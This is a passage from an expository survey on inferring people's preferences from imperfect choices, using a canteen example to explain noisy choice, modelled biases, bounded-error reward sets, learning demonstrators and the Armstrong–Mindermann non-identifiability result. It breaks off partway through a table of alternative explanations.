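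Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model reinterpret what people say they prefer. The formula also stops being a behavioural model once $\beta$ depends on which answer the person preferred. Suppose the sound answer scores 2 points higher, and $\beta$ is 0.9 if the person prefers it and 0.1 if they prefer the biased one. The formula then gives a probability of 0.86 that they prefer the sound answer and 0.45 that they prefer the biased one, which add up to more than 1. The method is better understood as a way of giving less weight to suspect judgements. An observer in the canteen could avoid this problem when lowering $\beta$ for the day the person was talking to a friend, because the friend would have been just as distracting whichever meal the person took.

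## Modelling particular limits: beliefs, memory, attention and self-control

Lowering β for a day when a friend distracts the person makes every mistake more likely, but it doesn't predict which one they will make. Many errors are systematic. Someone who has never heard that the canteen serves C, for example, will never take it, however much they would enjoy it.

A more specific approach is to assume that people choose as well as they can and to attribute their errors to false beliefs, poor memory, limited attention or priorities that change over time. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) describes the general theory behind this approach, computational rationality. It holds that people maximise expected utility within the limits of their minds and surroundings, and that their decisions look poor to an observer who doesn't know about those limits.

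### Inferring the utility and the limit together

Let $\theta$ stand for whatever limits the person, such as what they believe or how much they remember. The observer now needs a prior over $\theta$ as well as over utility functions, and a behavioural model that gives the probability of each action for every combination of the two. Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(U,\theta \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(U)\,P(\theta)\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, U, \theta)$$

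To find out what the person wants, the observer adds this up over all values of $\theta$:

$$P(U \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(U)\sum_\theta P(\theta)\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, U, \theta)$$

The same $\theta$ applies to every lunch, so a single false belief can explain the whole record. Under noisy choice, the person would have to make a separate mistake every day.

Suppose the canteen serves C from a counter round a corner. The observer thinks that the person's favourite is equally likely to be A or C, with the other in second place, and that there is one chance in five that the person doesn't know about C. Otherwise the person chooses perfectly. Someone who likes A best takes A in any case, and someone who likes C best takes A only if they don't know about C. After one lunch of A, the probability that A is the favourite is

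$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\cdot 0.2} = 0.83$$

After ten lunches of A, the probability that the person prefers A is still 0.83. If the observer had instead assumed that the person has a one-in-five chance of overlooking C each day, independently of other days, the odds that the person prefers A would be nearly ten million to one.

The lunches also raise the observer's probability that the person doesn't know about C from 0.2 to 1/3. Whether the person knows about C is now connected to what they like best, because a person who likes C best must be unaware of it. A sign for C at the entrance would settle both questions in a day. If the person sees it and still takes A, A is the favourite.

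### Doughnuts on the way to the café

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman made joint inferences of this kind about people with false beliefs and weak self-control. They represented weak self-control by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. If $k$ is 1 and each step is a day, waiting from today until tomorrow halves the value of a reward, but waiting from day 30 until day 31 reduces it by only 3 per cent. Someone who discounts this way takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. When day 30 comes, they switch to the \$100. The discount factor $\gamma$ can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion at every step.

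What such a person does depends on whether they foresee the change of mind. A naive planner expects to go on valuing things as they do now, whereas a sophisticated planner predicts their own later choices correctly. In the formal model, the expected utility of action $a$ for someone who considers it from $d$ steps away is

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

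The two planners differ in how they expect to choose the next action, $a'$. The naive planner expects to discount from delay $d+1$, while the sophisticated planner expects to discount afresh from delay 0. Both then choose by the noisy-choice formula, with $EU$ in place of $Q^*$.

In the main example, a person walks through a town that has a vegetarian café and two identical branches of a doughnut shop. One branch is on the direct road to the café, and the other is slightly nearer to the start. The person takes the direct road but stops at the doughnut shop on the way. Someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café would have walked on. But a naive planner might well take the direct road and then stop for a doughnut. A sophisticated planner with similar tastes would take a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

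Some made-up distances show how much we can learn from the route. Let $k$ be 1 and a doughnut be worth 6. From the start, the nearer branch is 4 steps away, the branch on the road is 5, and the café is 6 by the direct road or 7 by the detour. If the café is worth $V$, then at the start it seems worth $V/7$ by the direct road and $V/8$ by the detour, while the nearest doughnut seems worth $6/5 = 1.2$. At the door of the branch on the road, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, one step further on, seems worth $V/2$.

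A naive planner therefore sets out for the café and ends up with a doughnut if $V$ is between 8.4 and 12. A sophisticated planner takes the detour if $V$ is between 9.6 and 12. If $V$ is above 12, both can walk past the shop without giving in. So if an observer knows that the person is naive and how steeply they discount, and sees them end up with a doughnut on the way to the café, the observer can conclude that the person values the café between 1.4 and 2 times as much as the doughnut. The inference in Evans and colleagues' model has the same form. Either the person is naive or their choices are very noisy, and if the person is naive, they prefer the café to the doughnuts, but not by too much.

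A false belief can also explain the detour. Suppose the longer route passes a noodle shop that has closed. The person may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. They probably like noodles if they thought the shop was open, but if they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way.

In another example, the same person takes three walks, eating doughnuts on two and taking the detour to the café on the third. The model gave a probability of 59 per cent that the person prefers the café. A model that assumed fixed priorities inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café visit only as noise.

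Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 people one of the first two walks, after two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. These people rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, highest as an explanation. Other people saw a walk without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model's inferences also favoured those two explanations. This is probably because temptation explains the walk only if the café's value lies in a narrow range, as calculated above.

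For the set of three walks, 54 per cent of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59 per cent, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. An even split would still be surprising if people simply took the most frequent choice to be the favourite. A bigger weakness is that the walker was imaginary, so nobody could check either the model or the human judges against real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

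### Forgetting

People can also hold false beliefs because they forget. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a memory process with strength $\theta$ turns what the person has seen and done into a possibly corrupted record. The person applies Bayes' rule to this record as if it were accurate, then chooses nearly optimally given the resulting belief. This might lead someone who has misplaced a phone to search several unlikely places.

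Because old memories can change, the observer can't update the person's belief one step at a time and has to recompute it from everything the person might remember. There are soon too many possible memories to consider them all, so Zhu and colleagues keep a limited set of candidate values of $\theta$ and simulate some possible memories for each. After every action, they give more weight to the candidates whose simulated memories would have led to it.

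They tested this on simulated people in a T-shaped maze, where each person sees an object in a room at the bottom and has to walk to the matching arm at the top. The method recovered the strength of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use this estimate to decide whether a reminder would be enough or the person needs directions. But the simulated people behaved exactly as the observer's model assumed, and the observer already knew the maze, the form of the forgetting and the goal.

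An observer who doesn't know a person's goal might mistake forgetting for a preference. Suppose a notice at the canteen door says which of two counters has A that day, and the person goes to the other counter one day in five. If the observer knows that the person wants A, and that someone who has forgotten the notice picks a counter at random, the observer can infer that the person forgets on 40 per cent of days. If the observer doesn't know what the person wants, the same choices fit equally well with someone who always remembers the notice but wants a change one day in five. A second notice where the paths to the counters divide would help to distinguish the two explanations, because it would stop the trips to the other counter only if forgetting had caused them.

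### Limited attention

People have more control over what they notice than over what they forget. Theories of rational inattention assume that attention is costly, and that a person decides how closely to examine the options by weighing a better choice against the effort of looking. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applies this idea to people who compare pairs of answers from a language model. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value that the person would find after careful thought. The log odds of choosing the first answer are

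$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\beta$ is higher when the difference is easier to examine, and $\eta$ is a leaning towards one answer regardless of this difference, such as a habit of picking whichever comes first. The formula adds this leaning to noisy choice and gives each pair its own $\beta$. Xing presents it as a simplification that the theory motivates but doesn't strictly imply.

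An even split between two options may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Someone who takes A and C equally often may like them equally, or may not have noticed that C contains something that disagrees with them. An observer who assumes noisy choice with a fixed β concludes in both cases that the two are equally good.

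Uneven attention can also make the observer rank the options wrongly. In Xing's example, adapted here to meals, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The canteen offers two of them at a time, with each pair equally common. B is obviously better than C, but A's advantages are harder to notice. The person picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time, so the better meal wins a majority in every pair. However, noisy choice with a fixed β gives each meal a single score, and when all pairs are equally common, ranking the meals by score is the same as ranking them by total wins. If the person meets each pair 100 times, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times and A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times, so the observer ranks B first.

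The majority choice in each pair would give the right order here, because the person has no leaning towards any meal. If people may have leanings, their choices alone can't determine the order. Xing proved that for any utilities and any levels of attention, some set of leanings fits the choices exactly.

The observer could at least notice that something is wrong in this example. Under noisy choice with a fixed β, log odds add up, so someone who picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time should pick A over C 92 per cent of the time. Xing looked for departures from this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The departures made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations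 where sampling noise was the only cause ($p = 0.008$).

This doesn't show that limited attention was responsible. Xing points out that the votes came from many people and prompts, and that pooling them can itself create inconsistencies. The effect was also small, since representing the votes by a single score per model lost about 0.003 bits of information per comparison.

Limited attention also makes each choice less informative. Suppose the observer knows β, there are no leanings, and one option is better than the other by $\delta$. To identify the better one with an error rate of at most 5 per cent, the observer needs at least $3.24/(\beta\delta)^2$ choices. Halving β quadruples this minimum, and if β is zero, no number of choices is enough.

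### When a bias helps the observer

A limit can also make behaviour more informative if the observer understands the limit. *Human irrationality* tests this with simulated people who each depart from optimal planning in one way.

| Simulated bias | How the person departs from optimal planning |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Sometimes takes a worse action |
| Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
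| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or of bad outcomes |
| Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Short-sightedness (two versions) | Discounts the future too steeply, or looks only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future |

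The main test used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the person's bias and its strength, and made exact Bayesian inferences from records of up to 30 steps. Every bias except prospect bias had some strength at which the observer learned more about the reward function from a biased person than from an optimal one, and strong optimism helped most.

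This is because an optimal person may behave the same way under many different reward functions. Suppose A leaves the person queasy the next day, B is worth 7 and the discount factor is 0.9. Someone who plans ahead eats B whether the taste of A is worth 10 or 5. Someone who thinks only about today eats A in the first case and B in the second, so an observer who knows that they are short-sighted learns something about the taste of A. An observer who sees them eat A for lunch and wrongly believes that they plan ahead would conclude that its taste is worth more than 13.3.

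In some problems, an observer can learn nothing about the reward function from optimal behaviour but can recover it completely from noisy choices, because mistakes show how strong a preference is. This assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of each action.

A driving simulation with four possible reward functions showed a similar effect. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward function was, so the observer gained only 0.004 of the 1.39 nats of information needed to identify the reward function (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if speed mattered enough to them, and the observer gained 0.70 nats.

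These gains disappeared if the observer wrongly assumed noisy choice. The inferences could then be so poor that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. But in many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or who confused the two versions of short-sightedness, still did much better than one who assumed noisy choice.

The simulated people had only one bias each. Real people have a mixture, and nobody knows their true reward functions, so it would be difficult to run the same test on them.

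### Telling beliefs from wants

Even finding the right kind of limit is difficult, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead to the same action. Suppose the cook sometimes burns A, and a burnt A is worth nothing. B is worth 7, and the person takes B every day. They may value a good A at 10 but expect the cook to burn it four times in ten, which makes A worth 6 on average. Or they may trust the cook completely and value a good A at only 6. Under noisy choice, a person of either kind would take A by mistake equally often, because the probability of each choice depends only on the average values.

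The same problem arises when developers train AI systems on human judgements. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a rater who compares two routes for a self-driving car. One is short but runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer and safer. The short route is better if the car drives perfectly, but it could be disastrous if the car makes mistakes. The rater's answer therefore depends on both what they want from the journey and how well they think the car drives. An observer who assumed the rater expected perfect driving could take a preference for the longer route as a sign that the rater doesn't mind a long journey.

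In a simpler version, a safe action leads to a reward of 0 and a risky one leads to a second choice between +10 and −10. The rater should prefer the risky action only if the system will choose +10 more than half the time. Dandekar and colleagues propose a noisy-choice model in which raters judge each step by how well they imagine the system would do afterwards. In an experiment, changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities also changed their preferences.

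They also calculated an upper bound on the reward lost through a mistaken belief. Suppose the rater's estimate of the value of one action differs by $\delta$ from the estimate that would lead to the best training result. If the rater's preferences contain no noise and the system follows all of them, the trained system loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected total reward. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is ten times the rater's error. In simulations, raters were often wrong to assume that the system would behave optimally.

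Observing more choices in the same setting won't separate beliefs from utilities, as Rawat and Rust explain by counting unknowns. If a diner is either hungry or queasy and chooses among four meals, their policy has six independent probabilities. But the observer wants to infer 17 unknowns: eight rewards, eight beliefs about the next day's state and a discount factor. The observer therefore needs further assumptions or another kind of data.

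Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then measure how often the cook burns A and assume that the person knows this frequency. This makes the problem much easier but rules out false beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from observed transitions implicitly rely on the same assumption. The observer may also have to fix the reward of one action in each state, for example by giving skipping lunch a value of zero. If that value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly but still have the wrong rewards and make wrong predictions for a new situation.

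If the observer already knows what the person wants, the person's choices can reveal their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, so the directions of their serves reveal what they believe about their chances. The study attributes their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. In the canteen, the observer could offer the person a choice between a bet that pays £5 if the cook has burnt today's A and one that pays £5 with a probability of 0.3. Choosing the first suggests that the person thinks the cook burns A more than 30 per cent of the time, however much they like its taste.

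Another way to separate the two is to change what the person believes. Suppose the cook really burns A only one time in ten, and the observer shows the person the kitchen's records. Someone who thinks a good A is worth 10 now expects A to be worth 9 on average and switches to it, while someone who thinks a good A is worth 6 stays with B. The test works only if the person believes the records, and someone who is still learning about the cook may take a while to switch.

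### Whether "optimal given the limits" explains anything

If an observer can invent a new limit for every error, describing the person as optimal given their limits explains nothing. The observer could say that someone who dislikes D but eats it every day believes it prevents colds, and that someone who takes a different meal each day for no apparent reason has forgotten which one they like. An observer who left the form of the errors completely open would have even more freedom to explain behaviour.

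Krishnamurthy gives two conditions for testing whether a person's behaviour fits rational inattention. The observer watches the person in at least two settings where the rewards differ but a given level of attention takes the same effort, and knows the true state of the world each time. First, given what the person seems to have known, no other action would have been better. Second, the person couldn't have obtained a higher total reward by swapping their levels of attention between settings.

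Suppose that each day either meal A or meal B is fresh, with equal probability, and the person has to look closely to see which. In one setting, picking the fresh meal is worth 1, and the person gets it right 90 per cent of the time. In the other it is worth 10, and they get it right 60 per cent of the time. Their average rewards in the two settings add up to 0.9 + 6 = 6.9. If they had swapped their levels of attention between the settings, the total would have been 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. The swap would have taken no extra effort, so this behaviour can't be optimal, whatever effort each level of attention takes.

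But this conclusion depends on knowing the rewards. An observer who didn't know them could say that the person cared more about freshness in the first setting. Krishnamurthy notes that the test rules out little when both the utility function and the cost of attention are unknown, and that a constant utility function with zero cost of attention always passes it. The observer can exclude this case by assuming that the person's choices are better than the alternatives by some margin. Random tie-breaking also needs an added assumption to rule out constant utility.

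A claim that someone has a particular limit is more convincing if there is evidence for the limit apart from the choices it is meant to explain. For example, a memory test given elsewhere could predict how often someone will go to the wrong counter in the canteen, and the second notice should then prevent most of those errors. Dandekar and colleagues came close to this standard by changing people's beliefs and observing the effect on their preferences. Such evidence is still scarce for inferring utilities. Rawat and Rust say that relatively little work has been done on distinguishing people who can't find the best action from people who act on irrational beliefs.

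It may also be unclear whether a behaviour reflects a limit at all. Evans and colleagues treat the walker's undiscounted utilities as the real preferences, which makes the doughnut a lapse. Someone else might say the walker's real preference was the one at the shop door and the earlier plan was the mistake. Both views predict the same walk, but an assistant would have to choose whether to help the walker avoid the shop or get there sooner. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. That regret is a reason to count the smoking as a lapse, but an observer who recorded only the smoking would not learn of it.

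## Assuming only a bound on the person's errors

An observer who doesn't trust any model of how mistakes happen can make the weaker assumption that the person's choices give them, on average, at most ε less utility than the best available choices would. The observer then keeps every utility function for which this holds. If ε is zero, the result is the feasible reward set for a person who always chooses optimally.

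Suppose the person eats A on nine days and B on one. With utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1, their lunches have an average utility of 9.7, 0.3 less than if they ate A every day. These utilities are therefore feasible if ε is at least 0.3. The bound limits how much utility the person loses through errors but assumes nothing about why they make them, so they could have eaten B because of distraction, habit or a false belief.

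Assuming only a bound on errors helps with repeated mistakes, which mislead an observer who assumes noisy choice. If the person would enjoy C most, at 10, but eats A, worth 7, every day out of habit, an ε of 3 keeps the true utilities feasible however many lunches the observer sees. But the observer learns only that no meal is more than 3 better than A.

### What the allowance lets back in

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, state the condition for problems with several steps. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of steps on which the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. A reward function $R$ is feasible if

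$$\max_{d'} \sum_{s,a} d'(s,a)\,R(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R(s,a) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

where $d'$ runs over the shares that any policy could produce. The left side is the person's average loss per step. For each $d'$ the condition is linear in the rewards, so a computer can search the feasible set by linear programming.

A constant reward makes the left side of the inequality zero, so it always satisfies the bound. Unlike random tie-breaking, a bound on losses doesn't assign probabilities to choices, so under this assumption choosing A for lunch ten times isn't evidence against indifference.

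A positive ε also admits many utility functions that exact optimality would exclude. Under the reverse preferences, 1, 4, 7 and 10, the nine lunches of A and one of B fall short of the best option by an average of 8.7. Dividing those utilities by 29 reduces the average loss to 0.3, which an ε of 0.3 allows. The choice of units therefore matters, although it made no difference under optimal choice. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

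This still leaves every reward function under which the best and worst policies differ by less than ε. If ε is 0.05, utilities of 0.24 for A, B and C and 0.28 for D are feasible whatever the person eats, because the best and worst lunches differ by only 0.04, so the observer can never rule out a slight preference for D.

### Several imperfect people

Observing people with the same tastes but different skills can narrow the set of possible utilities. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, studied an observer who watches one optimal person and several others whose losses have known limits. Suppose one diner always takes A, which is optimal, and another always takes B and is known to lose at most 0.1 by doing so. The first diner's choices show that A is at least as good as B, and the second diner's choices show that A is at most 0.1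 better. A less skilled person's choices are informative here only if they differ from the optimal person's and the limit on the less skilled person's losses is fairly tight.

Kim and colleagues assume only a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal. They keep the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and it shrinks the set exactly when the new person's behaviour would fall short by more than their limit under some remaining reward.

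Assuming only a bound on errors treats unreliable people differently from maximising a likelihood. Suppose one careful diner nearly always takes A and a large crowd always takes B. The observer knows that the crowd may be choosing very badly, so sets each member's limit at 1, the largest possible loss on this scale. The crowd's choices then rule out no reward function, however large the crowd is. Kim and colleagues proved that a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward function to everyone using the causal-entropy model, will rank B above A if the crowd is large enough. This holds even if the method assigns the crowd more noise, provided that it fixes the noise levels in advance. The bound's advantage depends on the observer knowing which people may be choosing badly.

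Kim and colleagues also prove two guarantees about the worst-case shortfall, which is the most that the truly best policy could lose under any of the remaining rewards. Both assume that nobody's limit is tight enough to exclude the true rewards.

When some demonstrator, or an average of several, behaves much like the best policy, the worst-case shortfall is guaranteed to be at most the total difference between the demonstrator's shares of choices and the policy's, plus the corresponding ε. A diner who takes A nine times in ten and B once differs from a policy of always taking A by a total of 0.2, so with an ε of 0.05 the bound is 0.25. The true worst-case shortfall is lower. If B were better than A by $g$, this diner would lose $0.9g$, which can't exceed 0.05, so $g$ can be at most 0.056.

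The other guarantee doesn't require anyone to behave like the best policy. Take a wrong reward function under which the best policy falls short by more than $\delta$. If the best policy still beats some demonstrator by more than $\varepsilon - \delta$ under these rewards, that demonstrator's total loss is more than

$$\delta + (\varepsilon - \delta) = \varepsilon$$

and their limit excludes the reward function. If the demonstrators exclude every such function in this way, the worst-case shortfall is at most $\delta$.

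Kim and colleagues call this condition sufficient coverage, but it is very hard to meet. Suppose A is truly best, and consider a utility of 1 for D and 0 for everything else. Someone who always eats A would then get nothing, so they could not outscore any demonstrator. The condition therefore holds only if $\delta$ is at least 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing in the canteen. The same difficulty arises in longer problems whenever the best policy never takes an action that another policy could take often.

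Neither guarantee excludes constant rewards, because no policy falls short under them.

### Comparing people with a worse baseline

Kim and colleagues choose one reward function from the feasible set by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy that the observer knows, or assumes, to be much worse. They pick the feasible reward function under which the demonstrators' average performance exceeds the baseline's by the most. A constant reward makes this difference zero, so it is not chosen if the demonstrators do better than the baseline under any other feasible reward.

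In the canteen, the baseline could be a diner who picks meals at random. For the record of nine lunches of A and one of B, the method selects these utilities:

| ε | A | B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With no allowance for error, the lunch of B again implies a tie. As the allowance grows, B can be further behind A.

Like random tie-breaking, the baseline adds the assumption that the person's behaviour is better than random choice. If the person is indifferent, the method will still usually infer a preference, based on which meals they happened to eat more often.

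Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid of 400 squares with 20 portals. The best policy used the right portals to reach a goal. Each demonstrator knew about only some of the portals and ignored the rest. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred rewards with 1 to 20 demonstrators, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum-entropy method |
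|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 to 0.002 | 0.594 to 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 0.389 to 0.043 | 0.564 to 0.550 |

The twentieth demonstrator in that test knew every portal and so was optimal, which makes the final figure of 0.002 less surprising. The second row is better evidence that people with different partial knowledge can together reveal the goal.

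The good results are probably due mostly to the baseline. Every demonstrator had an ε of 0.1, so the feasible set still contained rewards under which the best policy would lose 0.1. The results of 0.002 and 0.043 must therefore depend on which feasible reward the method selected. The measure is also lenient, because a constant reward would have received a perfect score of zero.

In another test, a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Given a correct answer and one with a single wrong tool, the trained model scored the correct answer higher 70.2 per cent of the time on average. This rate rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per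 cent, which is worse than guessing.

This comparison gives the feasible-set method an advantage, because its baseline answer replaced every tool with "unknown", the same word that the demonstrators used for their mistakes. The baseline therefore contained direct information about what a mistake looked like, which the maximum-entropy method lacked. A real assistant would seldom have such an informative baseline.

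### Where the bound comes from

The observer has to get ε from somewhere other than the choices, because the ten lunches fit every row of the canteen table, from a tie between A and B to B being worth no more than C or D. Setting ε too low can also rule out the person's true utilities. On Kim and colleagues' scale, someone with true utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 loses 0.0136 per lunch, so an ε of 0.01 would exclude those utilities.

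Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest starting with a large ε and reducing it gradually while checking how well the learned rewards perform. This check is harder with a real person than in a simulation, where the researcher knows the right answer, because a bound on losses doesn't predict any particular choice that the observer could compare with what the person does.

Economists have also treated ε as unknown. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, studied advertisers who bid for space next to Microsoft's search results. For each advertiser, they kept every combination of a value per click and an ε that fitted the bids. A larger ε admits more values. Some listings fitted with almost no error, but most had errors well above zero, which suggested that the advertisers were still learning how to bid. *The Economics of No-regret Learning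 Algorithms* (2026) describes the same kind of set and identifies the pair with the smallest error.

In the canteen, choosing the utility that implies the smallest error would always give a constant utility, under which the person loses nothing. This problem doesn't arise in auctions because advertisers pay in money. The observer knows what each bid cost, so the only unknown part of the utility is the value of a click, and an advertiser who didn't value clicks would have no reason to pay for them.

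### People who improve with practice

The errors that Nekipelov and colleagues allow for are a form of regret. Regret is the total reward a person has missed by not taking the best action from the start:

$$\text{regret}(T) = T \max_a R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t)$$

Suppose someone new to the canteen tries A, B, C and D on the first four days and then eats A every day. Their total regret reaches 0 + 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 and stops growing, so their average regret per lunch is 1.8 after ten days and 0.18 after a hundred. If someone eats B every day out of habit, their average regret stays at 3.

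In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning. They consider two alternative assumptions. The first is that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. The second is that the person always follows the noisy-choice formula with a fixed β, but applies it to estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time.

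| What the observer wants | Average regret vanishes | Choices converge to noisy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Actions nearly as good as the best one | Guaranteed | Open |
| The noisy-choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | Impossible | Open |
| The rewards themselves | Impossible | Guaranteed, with conditions |

If the person's average regret vanishes, the observer can find good actions by copying the person's last choice. In the canteen, an assistant that orders whatever the newcomer ate the day before makes the same mistakes a day later. Even if it starts by guessing D, it loses only 9 more than the newcomer did.

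The impossibility results rely on the example of a person who chooses meal A on the first day and every day after. This person has zero regret whether A is the only good meal or all four meals are equally good, so a longer record need not reduce the error in the inferred rewards. A bound on regret therefore has the same weakness as a bound on errors.

If choices converge to noisy choice, the observer can recover the rewards by counting how often the person takes each action and inverting the noisy-choice formula. The person's early experiments distort the counts, but their influence fades. The observer must know β, and the guarantee holds only once the person has tried every action. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how rarely the person takes their least favourite action. With utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 and a β of 1, the person eats D so rarely that the bound on the error is multiplied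 by at least 8,500.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the other two entries in that column as open because they have conjectured bounds for them but not proved them. Accurate rewards would still reveal the best action once the guarantee applies. A larger concern is that the assumption may not fit people, since it requires their estimates to become perfect eventually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that it doesn't capture bounded rationality.

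### What changes of mind reveal

An observer who knows how a person learns can infer much more than these impossibility results suggest. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) showed that the timing of a learner's choices can reveal how much worse the rejected options are. Suppose a diner keeps trying every meal until it is clearly worse than another. If they give up D after three attempts and B after twenty, B must be closer in value to A than D is.

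Someone who decides in advance to try each meal five times and then settle on the best can have low regret, but the timing of their choices would be the same whatever they thought of the meals, so an observer can't use it to infer how much they like each one. Even if the observer knows the person's learning rule, the accuracy of the inference depends on how much the person explores. Guo and colleagues proved that if someone tries an option $n$ times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below $1/(16\sqrt{n})$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

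In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than a person who already knows the environment and makes random mistakes. In their simplest example, one button on a machine usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana. If the machine is so unreliable that the buttons make no difference, a person who knows this will press either, and their choices reveal nothing. A learner who presses a button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they like apples and switch if they don't. The learner is wrong to think the button made a difference, but an observer who can see the fruit and knows how the learner reasons can infer what they like.

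They compared the two kinds of person on a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions. The learner was more informative than the other person when choices were noisy (β = 2), and less informative when β was 10. When the observer wrongly assumed that the learner's choices followed a fixed noisy rule, the probability given to the true rewards after 181 attempts was barely above the initial 4 per cent. Getting a detail of the learning rule wrong mattered less. For one learner, that probability stayed at 20 per cent or more across most of the settings the observer might have assumed.

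All of these learners were simulated, and the observer knew their initial estimates and their β. The result is therefore compatible with those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose observer knows only that regret is low. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) makes the related point that the usual methods assume people know what their options are worth, at least well enough to choose the best.

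A learner's choices may also reflect beliefs that never become accurate. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover how much better the learner thinks one option is than another. Their method needs the probability of each choice at each stage of learning. In one simulation, they estimated it from learners that kept the same probabilities for at least 500 choices at a time, but a person choosing lunch would change their mind much sooner. The estimates also become unstable once the learner settles on one option, because large and small differences in how the learner rates the options then lead to nearly the same behaviour. If the cook burnt the newcomer's first C and the newcomer never ordered it again, this method could recover at most the newcomer's low opinion of C. The observer still wouldn't know whether the newcomer would enjoy C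 properly cooked.

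## Inferring the errors and the utility together

Each method so far assumes something about the person's errors: that there are none, that they are random, that they come from a particular limit, or that they reduce utility by at most ε. With a long enough record of choices, an observer might hope to infer both what the person wants and what errors they make, without such an assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps reward functions to policies and contains all the person's skill, biases and slips. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$, meaning that someone with that planner and reward function would follow exactly that policy. To separate this problem from a shortage of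 data, they suppose the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have not yet arisen.

### Five explanations of the same lunches

Suppose the person takes A on nine days, then takes B on the tenth while talking to a friend. The observer knows the person's whole policy, which is to take B when distracted and A otherwise. Here are five compatible pairs, each with the meals an assistant would serve if it maximised the utility in that pair.

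| Utility | Planner | What an assistant would serve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for A, 7 for B, 4 for C, 1 for D | Takes the best meal, or B when distracted | A |
| 1 for the meal the person would take that day, 0 for the others | Always takes the best meal | A, or B when the person is distracted |
| −1 for the meal the person would take that day, 0 for the others | Always takes the worst meal | Anything except what the person would take |
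| 0 for every meal | Takes A, or B when distracted, whatever the utilities are | Anything |
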